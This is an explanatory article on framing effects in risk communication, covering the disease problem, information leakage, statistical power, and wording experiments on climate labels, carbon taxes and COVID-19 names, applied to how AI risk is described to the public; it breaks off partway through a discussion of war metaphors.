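# How Word Choice in AI Risk Communication Shifts Public and Policymaker Judgments

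## What a wording experiment measures

AI risk communication means telling the public and policymakers what harm artificial intelligence might do, from lost jobs to human extinction. Writers often use different words for the same thing. Some call the spread of AI capabilities "proliferation" and others call it "diffusion", and OpenAI is a "lab" in one article and a "company" in the next. Psychologists and political scientists have studied choices like these since about 1980, mostly on subjects other than AI. They use the term "framing effect" for a change in people's judgments that comes from how someone presents a matter.

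Researchers who study wording mainly use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents different wordings and compare the answers. The answers usually concern either risk perception (how likely and how bad people think a harm is) or policy support (whether they favour a specific measure, such as a licensing law). A change in wording can affect risk perception without affecting policy support.

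### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment in the field, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States faced a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C.

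A and C are the same programme, since if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. All four options save 200 lives on average. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so it was not limited to undergraduates.

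Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so the outcomes count as gains, while "die" sets it at none, so they count as losses. If, for illustration, the felt value of x lives is the square root of x, saving 200 for certain feels worth about 14 and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 8, so people choose the sure option. Losing 400 for certain feels as bad as 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 only as bad as 16, so they choose the gamble. According to the theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities less than their full weight, which strengthens the preference in both versions.

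Later work has also found the reversal, but with a smaller effect. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled the results of 136 papers on risky choices, with nearly 30,000 participants. He found a small to moderate overall effect that varied widely between research designs. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem in the Many Labs replication project, with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, and found an effect a little over half the original size. Critics, including Kühberger, have questioned whether the two versions are exactly equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200.

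### Equivalence frames, emphasis frames and labels

The disease problem compares two equivalence frames, meaning wordings that state the same facts. An AI warning could also use equivalence frames, such as "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" and "a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe". If answers differ between such wordings, the presentation caused the difference, because the facts are the same.

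Most wording choices in public debate also change which facts people hear. An advocate who warns about lost jobs instead of extinction is using an emphasis frame, which stresses one true aspect of a matter over others. Readers of the two warnings learn different things, so a gap between their answers may be an ordinary response to different facts and should not count as evidence that words alone steer people.

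A label is the name a message uses for a thing, and a label experiment changes only that name, for example by asking otherwise identical questions about "AI" or an "algorithm". Labels are rarely equivalence frames, because two names rarely mean quite the same thing. A respondent who reads "algorithm" may picture a spreadsheet formula, while one who reads "AI" may picture ChatGPT, so both may be giving honest answers about different things. Respondents may also picture different things when they read "global warming" and "climate change".

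Pollsters can also shift their totals by changing the answer options. A question that offers only "regulate" and "do not regulate" will usually produce a larger majority for regulation than one that also offers "not sure", even if every respondent reads the same description of AI.

### How a word moves a judgment

What a difference between wordings means depends on how the word did its work.

The wording may have worked by association. People rate ground beef as better tasting and less greasy when it is described as "75% lean" than when it is described as "25% fat". The psychologist Irwin Levin and his colleagues attributed this to the pleasant associations of "lean" and the unpleasant ones of "fat". Under a related proposal, query theory, the word determines which evidence people look for first, and they find more of that evidence. On both accounts the effect is a bias, since neither the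 associations nor the order of the search has any bearing on the quality of the beef.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that many framing effects are more sensible than that. A speaker's choice among equivalent descriptions depends on what the speaker knows and thinks, so a listener can learn something from it. They call this information leakage. Suppose that doctors quote a treatment's "mortality rate" 60 per cent of the time when the treatment is deadlier than usual, and 30 per cent of the time when it is not (the numbers are invented). A patient who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and then hears "mortality rate" should put the chance of an unusually deadly treatment at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two in three. Hearing the same statistic as a survival rate would have given the patient different evidence.

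Speakers do seem more likely to mention whatever exceeds expectation. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, others had the reverse, and the experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of the people with the mostly white die described the result by its black rolls, compared with 36 per cent of those with the mostly black die. Listeners pick up on this habit. When an experimenter asked participants to pour water from a full glass into an empty one and then set down "a half-empty cup", they more often chose the glass that had started out full. Follow-up questions showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the test.

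It is still unclear whether leakage explains the disease problem, as Sher and McKenzie concede. They gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. So a committee member who hears "200 people will be saved" has some reason to think the speaker prefers that programme. But participants tended to describe the gamble with both words, "saved" for one outcome and "die" for the other. The 1981 versions never mix the two, so this result applies to only part of the original problem.

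*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) came closer to separating inference from association. Undergraduates played recruiters for a college basketball team and rated a high-school player's value to the team from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 among those who read that he "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 among those who read that he "missed 60%". Other undergraduates read one of the two versions and only guessed how a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%, a higher standard that would make the same player look worse.

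The experimenters then passed each guess to a new participant, who read the player's record in both forms at once. These participants still rated the player at 5.50 when the guess they received came from a "made" reader and at 4.46 when it came from a "missed" reader. Inference alone thus produced a gap of about one point out of ten, compared with a point and a half for the wording. In another experiment, the wording had less effect on people who knew basketball well, as expected if people who already know the typical figure have less to infer. By the same reasoning, wording should matter more on subjects that respondents know little about, which for most of them include the technical side of AI risk.

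Listeners can also infer a speaker's political side from a word. Where politicians of one party favour a term, listeners may agree or object before considering what was said. This is also leakage, but the leaked information concerns the speaker's allegiance. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Voters reacted to frames and party cues by relying more on their existing party attachments, whichever way the frame pointed. An average over all respondents can hide such reactions. If a term moves one camp up by five points and an equally large camp down by five, the average effect is zero.

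The distinction also matters for whether a vivid wording counts as manipulation, since a word that leaks true information has told the listener something.

### How big, and how many people

Random assignment allows researchers to attribute differences in answers to the wording. When people are randomly assigned to read different wordings, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any difference in their answers then comes from the wording or from chance. A pollster who asks about "AI" in March and "algorithms" in June can't tell whether a difference comes from the wording or from news in between.

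Researchers report the gap between yes-or-no answers in percentage points. A rise from 40 to 45 per cent is 5 points, or a 12.5 per cent increase relative to the original 40. For ratings, they often divide the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average, and call the result d. In the basketball experiment, the "made" and "missed" averages were 1.51 apart and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.9, which gives a d of 0.81. The statistician Jacob Cohen's convention calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Yes-or-no answers also have a standard deviation, close to 0.5 when opinion splits evenly, so a 5-point shift near 50 per cent is a d of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1.

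Small effects are hard to tell from luck, and the number of people a study needs grows quickly as the effect shrinks. The usual rule of thumb is

n per group ≈ 16/d²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the customary statistical test, which has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80 per cent power.

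To detect a 5-point shift near 50 per cent, a researcher needs about 1,600 people in each group. For a 2-point shift, d is 0.04 and each group needs about 9,800 people (using the unrounded 15.7). Each extra wording needs another group of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's 50-point gap would probably have shown up with fewer than 20 people per version.

The rule is more useful in reverse for reading other people's surveys, because it gives the smallest effect a survey can reliably detect. A poll of 1,000 people that tests two wordings has 500 in each group and can reliably detect a d of about 0.18, or 9 points. If such a poll finds no difference, that rules out only effects large enough for it to detect, and a real shift of 3 or 4 points may still exist.

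Small studies that do find an effect tend to overstate it. With 200 people per wording, a gap must reach about 10 percentage points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true shift is 3 points, any study that passes has overstated it at least threefold, and researchers often leave the studies that fail unpublished. Some of this caution applies to the basketball experiment. It had 130 participants working from other people's guesses, split into two groups. That is enough to reliably detect a d of about 0.5, but the measured effect was 0.40. It is fair to conclude that inference contributes to the framing effect, but how much of the effect it accounts for is much less certain.

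### Political frames, opponents and time

The best single summary of framing effects on political questions is Amsalem and Zoizner's (2020) meta-analysis, *Real, but Limited*. It combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. A medium effect in Cohen's sense would shift an evenly split yes-or-no question by some 20 to 25 percentage points. But the experiments used different types of frame, including ones that changed the information in the message, so there is little reason to expect a one-word change to have as large an effect. The finding on behaviour is discouraging for campaigners who hope a better phrase will get people to write to their representatives.

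Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied that situation in 2007, with adults and students, on two issues: a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first tested which arguments people found strong or weak, then gave participants different mixtures. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving opinion near that of people who had read no argument. A strong argument beat a weak one, and the weak one sometimes pushed people away from the side it supported. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people heard it, and repeating a weak argument gained little.

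People who think AI risk is overblown have their own phrases. A survey that tests only one side's wording measures how that wording would work if the other side said nothing, which makes it harder to find the most effective word for AI risk.

In a 2010 follow-up, Chong and Druckman spread the competing messages over time. Messages that arrived together again neutralised one another. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the last one they had read, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who weighed the messages deliberately as they read held steadier opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first. An effect measured in a survey may therefore be mostly gone within a few weeks, at least among people who were not paying much attention, which is how most people encounter news about AI.

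### From the survey to public life

A one-off survey experiment shows a wording to someone who has agreed to read it, with no opposing message, and asks for an opinion a minute later. These conditions tend to inflate the result. Outside the survey, many people would never see the message, or would see half of it along with a rebuttal. Respondents also give up nothing by ticking "strongly support" for an AI law, whereas voting on the issue means giving up something else on the ballot. Wording probably shifts opinions more while people are undecided than it will once parties have taken sides. The Swiss referendum followed this pattern, and AI policy could too.

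Other features of a single survey push the estimate down. Respondents have already had years of exposure to the wording, a problem that Druckman and Thomas Leeper call pretreatment. If people have read about an "AI race" in a hundred headlines, one more will hardly move them, and the experiment will yield a null result even though the phrase influenced them long ago. Campaigns also repeat their wording, so its effect has less time to fade than it does after a single reading in a survey. And a label may matter most among the people who write the headlines and draft the bills, by settling which committee takes up a subject or which older technology everyone compares it with. A survey that randomises wording among ordinary readers cannot detect that effect.

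A small effect can still matter. A lasting 2-point shift would decide a close referendum, and detecting it in an experiment that compares two wordings would take nearly 20,000 participants.

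## "Global warming", "climate change" and "climate crisis"

The longest series of label experiments concerns names for the effects of greenhouse gases on the planet. Scientists use "global warming" for the rise in average surface temperature and "climate change" for a wider set of changes, including heavier rain and more acidic oceans. Newspapers and pollsters mostly treat the two as synonyms. In 2002 Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, advised George W. Bush's administration to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening, and researchers have been testing versions of that idea since.

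### Belief under two names

*“Global Warming” or “Climate Change”?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) describes a spring 2009 survey of 2,267 members of an American web panel, each of whom received one of two versions of a question. One version mentioned the idea that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming". The other replaced these phrases with "changing" and "climate change". Respondents chose one of seven answers, from "definitely has not been happening" to "definitely has been happening".

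Counting everyone who at least leaned towards yes, 74.0 per cent believed in climate change and 67.7 per cent in global warming. Most of the gap came from Republicans, of whom 60.2 per cent believed in climate change and 44.0 per cent in global warming. Democrats answered both versions almost identically (86.4 and 86.9 per cent). The difference between the parties was therefore 43 points when the question used "global warming" and 26 points when it used "climate change".

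The researchers' explanation is that "global warming" implies rising temperatures, which a snowstorm seems to contradict, while "climate change" fits any weather. "Global warming" also suggests more strongly that humans are responsible, which many Republicans doubted. Democrats' belief was already high, so it had little room to rise, and their opinions may have been firmer. The team also counted pages on think tanks' websites and found that 9 of 12 conservative sites used "global warming" more often, while 10 of 14 liberal ones used "climate change" more often. So by then most conservative think tanks were not following Luntz's advice. He could still have been right that "global warming" sounds more frightening, even if fewer Republicans believed in it under that name.

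The experiment did not isolate the effect of the label, because the two versions also differed in saying "going up" or "changing". Schuldt repeated the comparison with other colleagues in 2012 and 2016. The table gives the percentage of respondents who said global warming or climate change was happening.

| Survey year | People | All, "global warming" | All, "climate change" | Republicans, "global warming" | Republicans, "climate change" |
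|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,261 | 67.7 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 60.2 |
| 2012 | 2,041 | 62.0 | 69.9 | 46.2 | 59.1 |
| 2016 | 1,450 | 80.9 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 74.4 |

The 2016 question left out temperature and asked only whether global warming, or climate change, "is really happening". The gap among Republicans was 8.9 points, down from 16.2 in 2009. The samples are too small to show that the temperature wording had produced half of the original effect. Allowing for chance, the 2016 gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points and the 2009 gap from 9 to 23. The number of answer options also fell from seven to three, with no "not sure". The 2016 survey does show that the label alone could still change some Republicans' answers.

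### Why other tests came out differently

Part of the disagreement comes from the question asked. Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick (2011) asked a national sample of Americans how serious a problem "global warming", "climate change" or "global climate change" was, with the term assigned at random. The sample as a whole rated global warming and climate change equally serious, and so did Independents, contrary to Luntz's prediction. But Republicans rated climate change as more serious and Democrats rated global warming as more serious, and these differences cancelled out in the average. In a similar experiment across 31 European countries, respondents rated the two equally serious.

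Two American surveys in 2014 seemed to disagree about whether the choice between "global warming" and "climate change" affects opinion. In the Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs. Climate Change* (2014), researchers at Yale and George Mason universities reported that "global warming" was associated with more emotional engagement and more support for action. Respondents were 13 percentage points more likely to call global warming bad than to call climate change bad, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What's scarier, 'climate change' or 'global warming'?*. Gallup asked whether the issue was a crisis, a major problem, a problem or not a real problem, and the share choosing each answer differed by no more than 4 points between the labels. Hope (2014), in *Does evidence suggest the words "global warming" make people care more*, noted that the press had reported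 both conclusions within two weeks.

These results can all be true. People associate "global warming" with heat and human blame, so the term may draw stronger feelings from those who accept that warming is happening and more disbelief from those who don't. Gallup's question combines feeling and belief, so the two effects could cancel out.

The effect of wording can also change over time. Soutter and Mõttus (2020), in *“Global warming” versus “Climate change”*, repeated the 2009 procedure in a preregistered study of 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The wording had no significant effect on belief. Conservatives believed less than liberals in all three countries, whichever term they read. *Shifting views on “global warming” and “climate change” in the United States* (2020) also reports no effect on whether Americans thought it was happening, but respondents attributed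 "climate change" to natural causes more than they did "global warming".

The effect on belief persists in some places. In 2021 Századvég Foundation, a Hungarian research institute, surveyed about 1,000 people by phone in each of 30 European countries. Belief was again higher when the question used "climate change", but worry and belief in a human cause did not differ, and people on the left and right reacted similarly. The belief question needed more rewording than the others to fit both labels, which may explain why it was the exception.

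The label's effect should also depend on how settled people's opinions are, but the evidence is mixed. Benjamin, Por and Budescu (2017), in *Climate Change Versus Global Warming*, expected strong partisans to hold deeper-seated beliefs and found larger effects among Independents and people disengaged from the issue. That fits the idea that people without a firm view rely more on the wording. Yet when Morin-Chassé and Lachapelle reanalysed Schuldt's 2012 data, they found that the label affected all Republicans, and strong Republicans most. Perhaps committed Republicans had learned to hear "global warming" as the other side's phrase. If so, the effect would fade once "climate change" sounded just as partisan. *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024), an article in The Conversation by researchers who study climate wording, does report that the old party differences between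 the two terms have faded.

### "Crisis", "emergency" and "justice"

Around 2019, activists and some newsrooms decided that "global warming" and "climate change" were too weak. Greta Thunberg asked people to say "climate breakdown, climate crisis, climate emergency" instead. The Guardian changed its style guide, and its editor, Katharine Viner, said "climate change" sounds "rather passive and gentle".

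In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed 2,333 Americans mock tweets from the Associated Press, each with a headline, an image and the opening of a story. The tweets used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and the stories covered climate impacts, action against climate change, or both. The term made no difference to fear, hope, the belief that people can solve the problem together, support for policies or intended political action. "Climate emergency", but not "climate crisis", made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did, perhaps because it sounded alarmist.

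With nearly 800 people per term, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 7 percentage points on an evenly split question, so smaller effects remain possible. Feldman told Grist, an environmental news site, that she saw two reasons for the null result. The tweets were short, and the phrases had become so common that readers may no longer notice them. The second reason is another example of the pretreatment problem. By one count, "climate emergency" was 76 times more common in 2021 than in 2018.

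The subject of the stories mattered more than the term. News of impacts raised fear and lowered people's belief that they could do anything, while news of action made people more hopeful and seemed more credible to them. The New Statesman (2021) cited the study to support a worry that crisis messaging makes people feel powerless, but the subject of the story produced that feeling, whichever term the tweet used.

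In *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, Hung and Bayrak (2020) asked 1,892 people in Taiwan 13 questions by telephone, using either "climate change" or "climate crisis" throughout. The two groups did not differ significantly on any question. The researchers did find backlash in some subgroups. For example, men asked about the "climate crisis" reported discussing it with friends less often than men asked about "climate change" did. This evidence is weak, because the researchers compared the labels on all 13 questions in each of ten subgroups. Of those 130 comparisons, about six or seven would be expected to appear significant by chance even if the label had no effect, and they found eight. One of the most striking, among people with individualist values, is based on fewer than 60 respondents.

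In the largest American comparison, *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?* (2024), Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra worked with the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of the 2009 experiment. They randomly assigned 5,137 people to questions about "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" or "climate justice". About 70 per cent said they were concerned about climate change or global warming, about 65 per cent about the climate crisis or emergency, and 48 per cent about climate justice. The stronger terms did not raise perceived urgency either. Support for climate policies and willingness to eat less red meat varied less, though "climate justice" again scored lowest.

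The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to familiarity. *Just say "climate change"*, a USC Price School press release, reports that 88 per cent of people knew "climate change" but only 33 per cent knew "climate justice". Bruine de Bruin says people can't be concerned about something they haven't heard of. Politics probably contributes too, since 71 per cent of Democrats but only 23 per cent of Republicans were concerned about climate justice.

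The release concludes that the gentler approach "is more effective", but the data don't establish this. Someone who worries a lot about rising temperatures may still say no when asked about "climate justice", because the phrase is unfamiliar or because it refers to something else, the unequal burden on poorer people. A low score for the term therefore doesn't mean that hearing it made anyone less worried about the climate. The 5-point deficit for "crisis" is ambiguous in the same way, since a person can be concerned about climate change but doubt that it is a crisis.

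Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, reduced that ambiguity by giving everyone the same definition and changing only the term. They tested ten terms, including "global heating", "carbon pollution" and "global boiling", on 6,132 people across two experiments, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States. Willingness to act was high (74 per cent in the first experiment, 57 per cent in the second) and did not depend on the term. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" fit the data, strongly favoured no effect. Young (2025), in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*, reported that the terms did not change concern or policy support in the American experiment either. That experiment had only 1,601 people, or about 160 per term, so it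 could easily have missed a 10-point difference between any two terms. The null result on willingness to act is more convincing because it held in both samples.

These findings don't settle which word a newspaper should use. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025), a former newsroom editor's reply to the studies, argues that precision matters in journalism, policy and law for its own sake. A writer who thinks "crisis" is accurate has a reason to use it even if it does not persuade readers.

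### "Carbon tax" and "carbon offset"

The name of a policy can matter more than the name of the problem. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010), in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, gave 898 Americans a one-page description of a surcharge on products that cause carbon emissions, to fund measures that reduce them. The descriptions differed only in the last sentence, which called the surcharge either a carbon tax or a carbon offset. Participants then chose between a cheaper and a more expensive version of each of four products, such as a return flight from New York to Los Angeles for $345, or for $352 with the surcharge.

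Pacific Standard's *A Tax By Any Other Name Gains Wider Support* reports that 50 to 60 per cent of each political group chose the more expensive option when the charge was called an "offset". When it was called a "tax", Republicans and Independents moved away from that option, but Democrats did not. The researchers also asked whether the charge should be compulsory. Mother Jones' *Just Don't Call It Carbon Tax* (2010) reports that Republicans and Independents would approve the same programme if it were called an offset, but not if it were called a tax.

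Their explanation was query theory, so in a second study they told people to list their thoughts in a set order. The party difference disappeared among those who complied, but BPS Research Digest's *How framing affects our thought processes* (2010) noted that 54 per cent of Republicans did not. The Republicans who complied may have disliked taxes less to begin with, which weakens the result's support for the theory.

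Villar and Krosnick found no such effect when they described the cost of climate legislation as "higher taxes" or "higher prices". The most likely reason is that "taxes" and "prices" both name a cost, whereas "offset" describes what the money is for, which is cancelling out the emissions from the buyer's flight. Hardisty and his colleagues may have measured the appeal of "offset" as much as the dislike of "tax".

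### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The experiments described so far changed a word or two, while *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell et al., 2024) changed whole messages. It collected 11 interventions from experts and tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One aimed to provoke negative emotion with grim facts about the climate. Another had people write a letter to a member of a future generation, and a third made climate change feel closer to their own lives.

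The researchers measured four outcomes. To measure belief, they asked participants to rate the accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", from 0 to 100. Participants also rated their support for nine policies, including higher carbon taxes, and said whether they would share climate information on social media. The fourth outcome was a tedious number-checking task that participants could do to have real trees planted.

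The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 per cent, and the letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The gains were largely limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change.

A campaigner who judged the messages by how often people shared them would have picked the gloomy one and learned almost nothing about whether it changed minds. Sharing takes one click, far less time and patience than the planting task required. Even a whole message raised belief and policy support by less than 3 per cent, which is a useful benchmark for judging the label experiments.

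### Applying the climate results to AI

The recent null results come from people who had heard "climate change" for decades and mostly had a view on it. Public opinion about AI risk is newer and less tied to party, and Benjamin and his colleagues found larger effects among people with weaker party attachments. The 2009 experiment may therefore be a better guide to AI than those from 2020 onwards. But the label shifted responses across the whole sample by only 6 points in that experiment, and by 2020 the effect no longer appeared in two replications.

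The partisan split over climate terms probably won't carry over to AI terms. Republicans reacted to "global warming" because they already doubted the science and perhaps because they knew who used the phrase. Nobody knows yet which voters will come to dislike which AI terms, so a campaign that picks a phrase because it tests well with one party today is guessing about how voters will react to it later.

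The effect of familiarity probably carries over to AI. Few people outside the field use the phrase "existential risk", so a poll that uses it may record low concern among people who are quite worried about AI. Adding a one-sentence definition, as Goldwert and her colleagues did, would help. Just as a snowstorm can make people doubt "global warming", a chatbot's silly mistake may make them doubt a dramatic term such as "superintelligence", although none of these studies tested that.

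The "carbon tax" result may be the most useful one for people drafting AI policy, because it depended on Americans' dislike of taxes, which existed long before anyone proposed taxing carbon. Americans also have opinions about licences, bans and federal agencies, and some of those opinions will carry over to an AI proposal that uses one of those terms.

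## Disease names, war metaphors and loss messages in the COVID-19 pandemic

Researchers ran wording experiments on COVID-19 while the outbreak was still going on, whereas most people had heard of climate change for years before researchers began testing its names. COVID-19 was new in January 2020 and had shut down much of the world by April. The experiments tested names for the disease, comparisons with war, and messages about what people would gain from precautions or lose without them.

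### "Chinese virus" and "COVID-19"

Journalists were already writing about the "Wuhan virus" when the World Health Organization (WHO) announced the name "COVID-19" on 11 February 2020. Its director-general, Tedros Ghebreyesus, said an official name would help prevent the use of "inaccurate or stigmatizing" ones. US President Donald Trump nevertheless used the phrase "Chinese virus", and critics warned that it would encourage attacks on people of Asian descent.

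Masters-Waage, Jha and Reb (2020), in *COVID-19, Coronavirus, Wuhan Virus, or China Virus?*, tested whether the name used for the disease affects attitudes towards Chinese people and fear of the virus. In April 2020 they gave 504 people in the United States, Canada and India an article about the disease under one of three names: COVID-19, coronavirus or Wuhan virus. Readers rated their warmth, admiration and sympathy towards Chinese people, their own anxiety, and how contagious and deadly the virus was. In August the team repeated the experiment with 412 people in the United States and India and added "China virus". The name had no significant effect on any of these ratings in either full sample. The researchers had suspected that scientific names would frighten people more because they are unfamiliar, but anxiety in April averaged about 3 out of 5 under every name.

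In a Bayesian analysis of the prejudice ratings, the data were about 20 times more likely if the name had no effect than if it had one. This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. With about 100 people per name in August, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Readers of "China virus" scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on prejudice than readers of "COVID-19", a difference that could easily be chance. In April, readers of "Wuhan virus" had scored slightly lower.

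Disease names seem to shift blame more easily than prejudice. *The real-world effects of calling the COVID-19 virus the “Chinese virus”* (Grabmeier) describes an experiment in which Ohio State University researchers showed Americans an invented news report that used either "Chinese virus" or "COVID-19". Those who read "Chinese virus" were more likely to blame China for the pandemic, although the effect was small compared with that of their existing attitudes. A reader can blame a government without disliking a people, and "Chinese virus" indicates where the outbreak began and probably whom the writer holds responsible. The phrase may still do harm. An article in The Conversation argues that such terms are unlikely to change anyone's beliefs but can trigger negative stereotypes, which can heighten prejudice.

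Other experiments changed the message, not just the name. Dhanani and Franz (2021), in *Why public health framing matters*, concluded that describing the virus by its country of origin or its likely economic damage may provoke prejudice and xenophobia, while stressing its severity probably doesn't. Kim, a Harvard researcher, found that messages about COVID-19 and its association with China had no effect on any measure of Americans' racial attitudes. Kim argues that views of Asian Americans are stable dispositions that shaped how people responded to the pandemic. But Lu, Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Attitudes toward Asians throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked a national sample whether they would live or work with someone of East or South Asian origin, and found that reminding people of the pandemic made them less willing. Asking about a particular neighbour or colleague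 may reveal a reaction that a general attitude scale misses.

Masters-Waage and his colleagues suggested that authorities might do better to spend their limited resources on something other than disease names, but their results don't establish this. Only about 2 per cent of their April sample was Chinese, so they could not say how the names affect Chinese people. They also acknowledge that "China virus" might have a different effect when a speaker uses it as an insult than when it appears in a neutral article.

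### Why the WHO changed its names

The WHO cared about disease names mostly because they could cause specific harms, rather than because they might shift average opinion. Its *best practices for the naming of new human infectious diseases* (2015) aimed to limit harm to trade, travel, tourism and animal welfare, and to avoid offending ethnic, regional or professional groups. When it announced the rules, the WHO (2015) cited "swine flu" and "Middle East Respiratory Syndrome" as names that had stigmatised communities or industries. Keiji Fukuda, then an assistant director-general, said that disease names had provoked backlashes against religious and ethnic groups and triggered needless slaughter of food animals. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Egypt ordered the slaughter of some 300,000 pigs, although people were catching the virus from one another.

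The rules tell scientists to build a name from symptoms, the people affected, severity, season and, if known, the germ responsible. They should avoid places, people's names, animals, foods and occupations, as well as "terms that incite undue fear", such as "unknown", "fatal" and "epidemic". These words can accurately describe a disease when doctors first report it, but a name tends to stick after doctors have learned more and updated their description.

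The WHO applied the same thinking to variants of the virus. Scientists had given them names such as B.1.1.7, which are hard to say and remember, so newspapers wrote about "the UK variant" or "the Indian variant". In May 2021 the WHO began calling the main variants by Greek letters, to give the public simple labels that did not stigmatise a country. That November it skipped two letters, Nu because it sounds like "new" and Xi because it is a common surname.

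The 2015 rules listed "monkey pox" among the names to avoid, but they covered only new diseases, so the name stayed. In 2022 the disease spread widely outside Africa, and the WHO received reports of racist and stigmatising language. That November it recommended "mpox", with both names in use for a year to limit confusion. The old name was also misleading. Researchers first found the virus in laboratory monkeys, but its natural hosts are more likely to be rodents.

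A survey experiment provides little evidence on whether these decisions were right, because the average answer may not change even if a name leads a few hundred people to harass their neighbours or one government to close a market.

### The pandemic as a war

In a televised address in March 2020, French president Emmanuel Macron told the country six times that it was at war. Other leaders used similar language, hoping to persuade people to accept restrictions. Critics feared that it would also make citizens tolerate authoritarian government. Both sides assumed that a metaphor changes how people reason about policy.

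The best-known evidence for that assumption concerns crime. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report that described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus, then asked what the city should do. According to *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021), readers of the "beast" version leaned towards more police and harsher enforcement, while readers of the "virus" version leaned towards social reforms such as reducing poverty. In a follow-up where people chose from a list of measures, the metaphor affected even those who hadn't noticed it.

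Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers then ran four experiments that included a version with no metaphor, to test whether "beast" pushed people towards policing or "virus" pushed them away from it. In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's preferences beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor, but support for enforcement rose after people read about crime in any version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that again showed an effect, and argued that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies. The dispute suggests that any effect is small enough to depend on the list of options and on what people already think.

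Panzeri and her colleagues ran their own test in Italy in June 2020, just after a strict lockdown. They gave 202 people six short texts about the pandemic, written either neutrally or with four to six war terms each. After each text, participants chose three of six options, half of which fitted a wartime outlook, such as temporarily suspending personal liberties. Readers of the war version chose an average of 3.4 warlike options out of a possible 18, compared with 3.0 for readers of the neutral version, a difference well within chance. Participants who were politically further to the right chose more warlike options if they read the war version, but not if they read the neutral one. The researchers were exploring about ten personal characteristics at once, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

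In *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!*, Schnepf and Christmann (2022) expected war words to raise fear and support for restrictions. Their three experiments used invented newspaper articles to compare "battle" or "war" with "struggle". Among 476 people in Germany, the choice of word made no overall difference. Among 430 Americans in July 2020, support for selective curfews was instead lower for readers of "war", averaging 6.9 out of 9 compared with 7.4 for readers of "struggle" (a d of about a third). Readers of "struggle" also thought the virus was spreading faster, though they were no more afraid of it. In a smaller American experiment that April, Republicans who read "battle" judged the spread slower than Republicans who read "struggle", perhaps because they suspected exaggeration.

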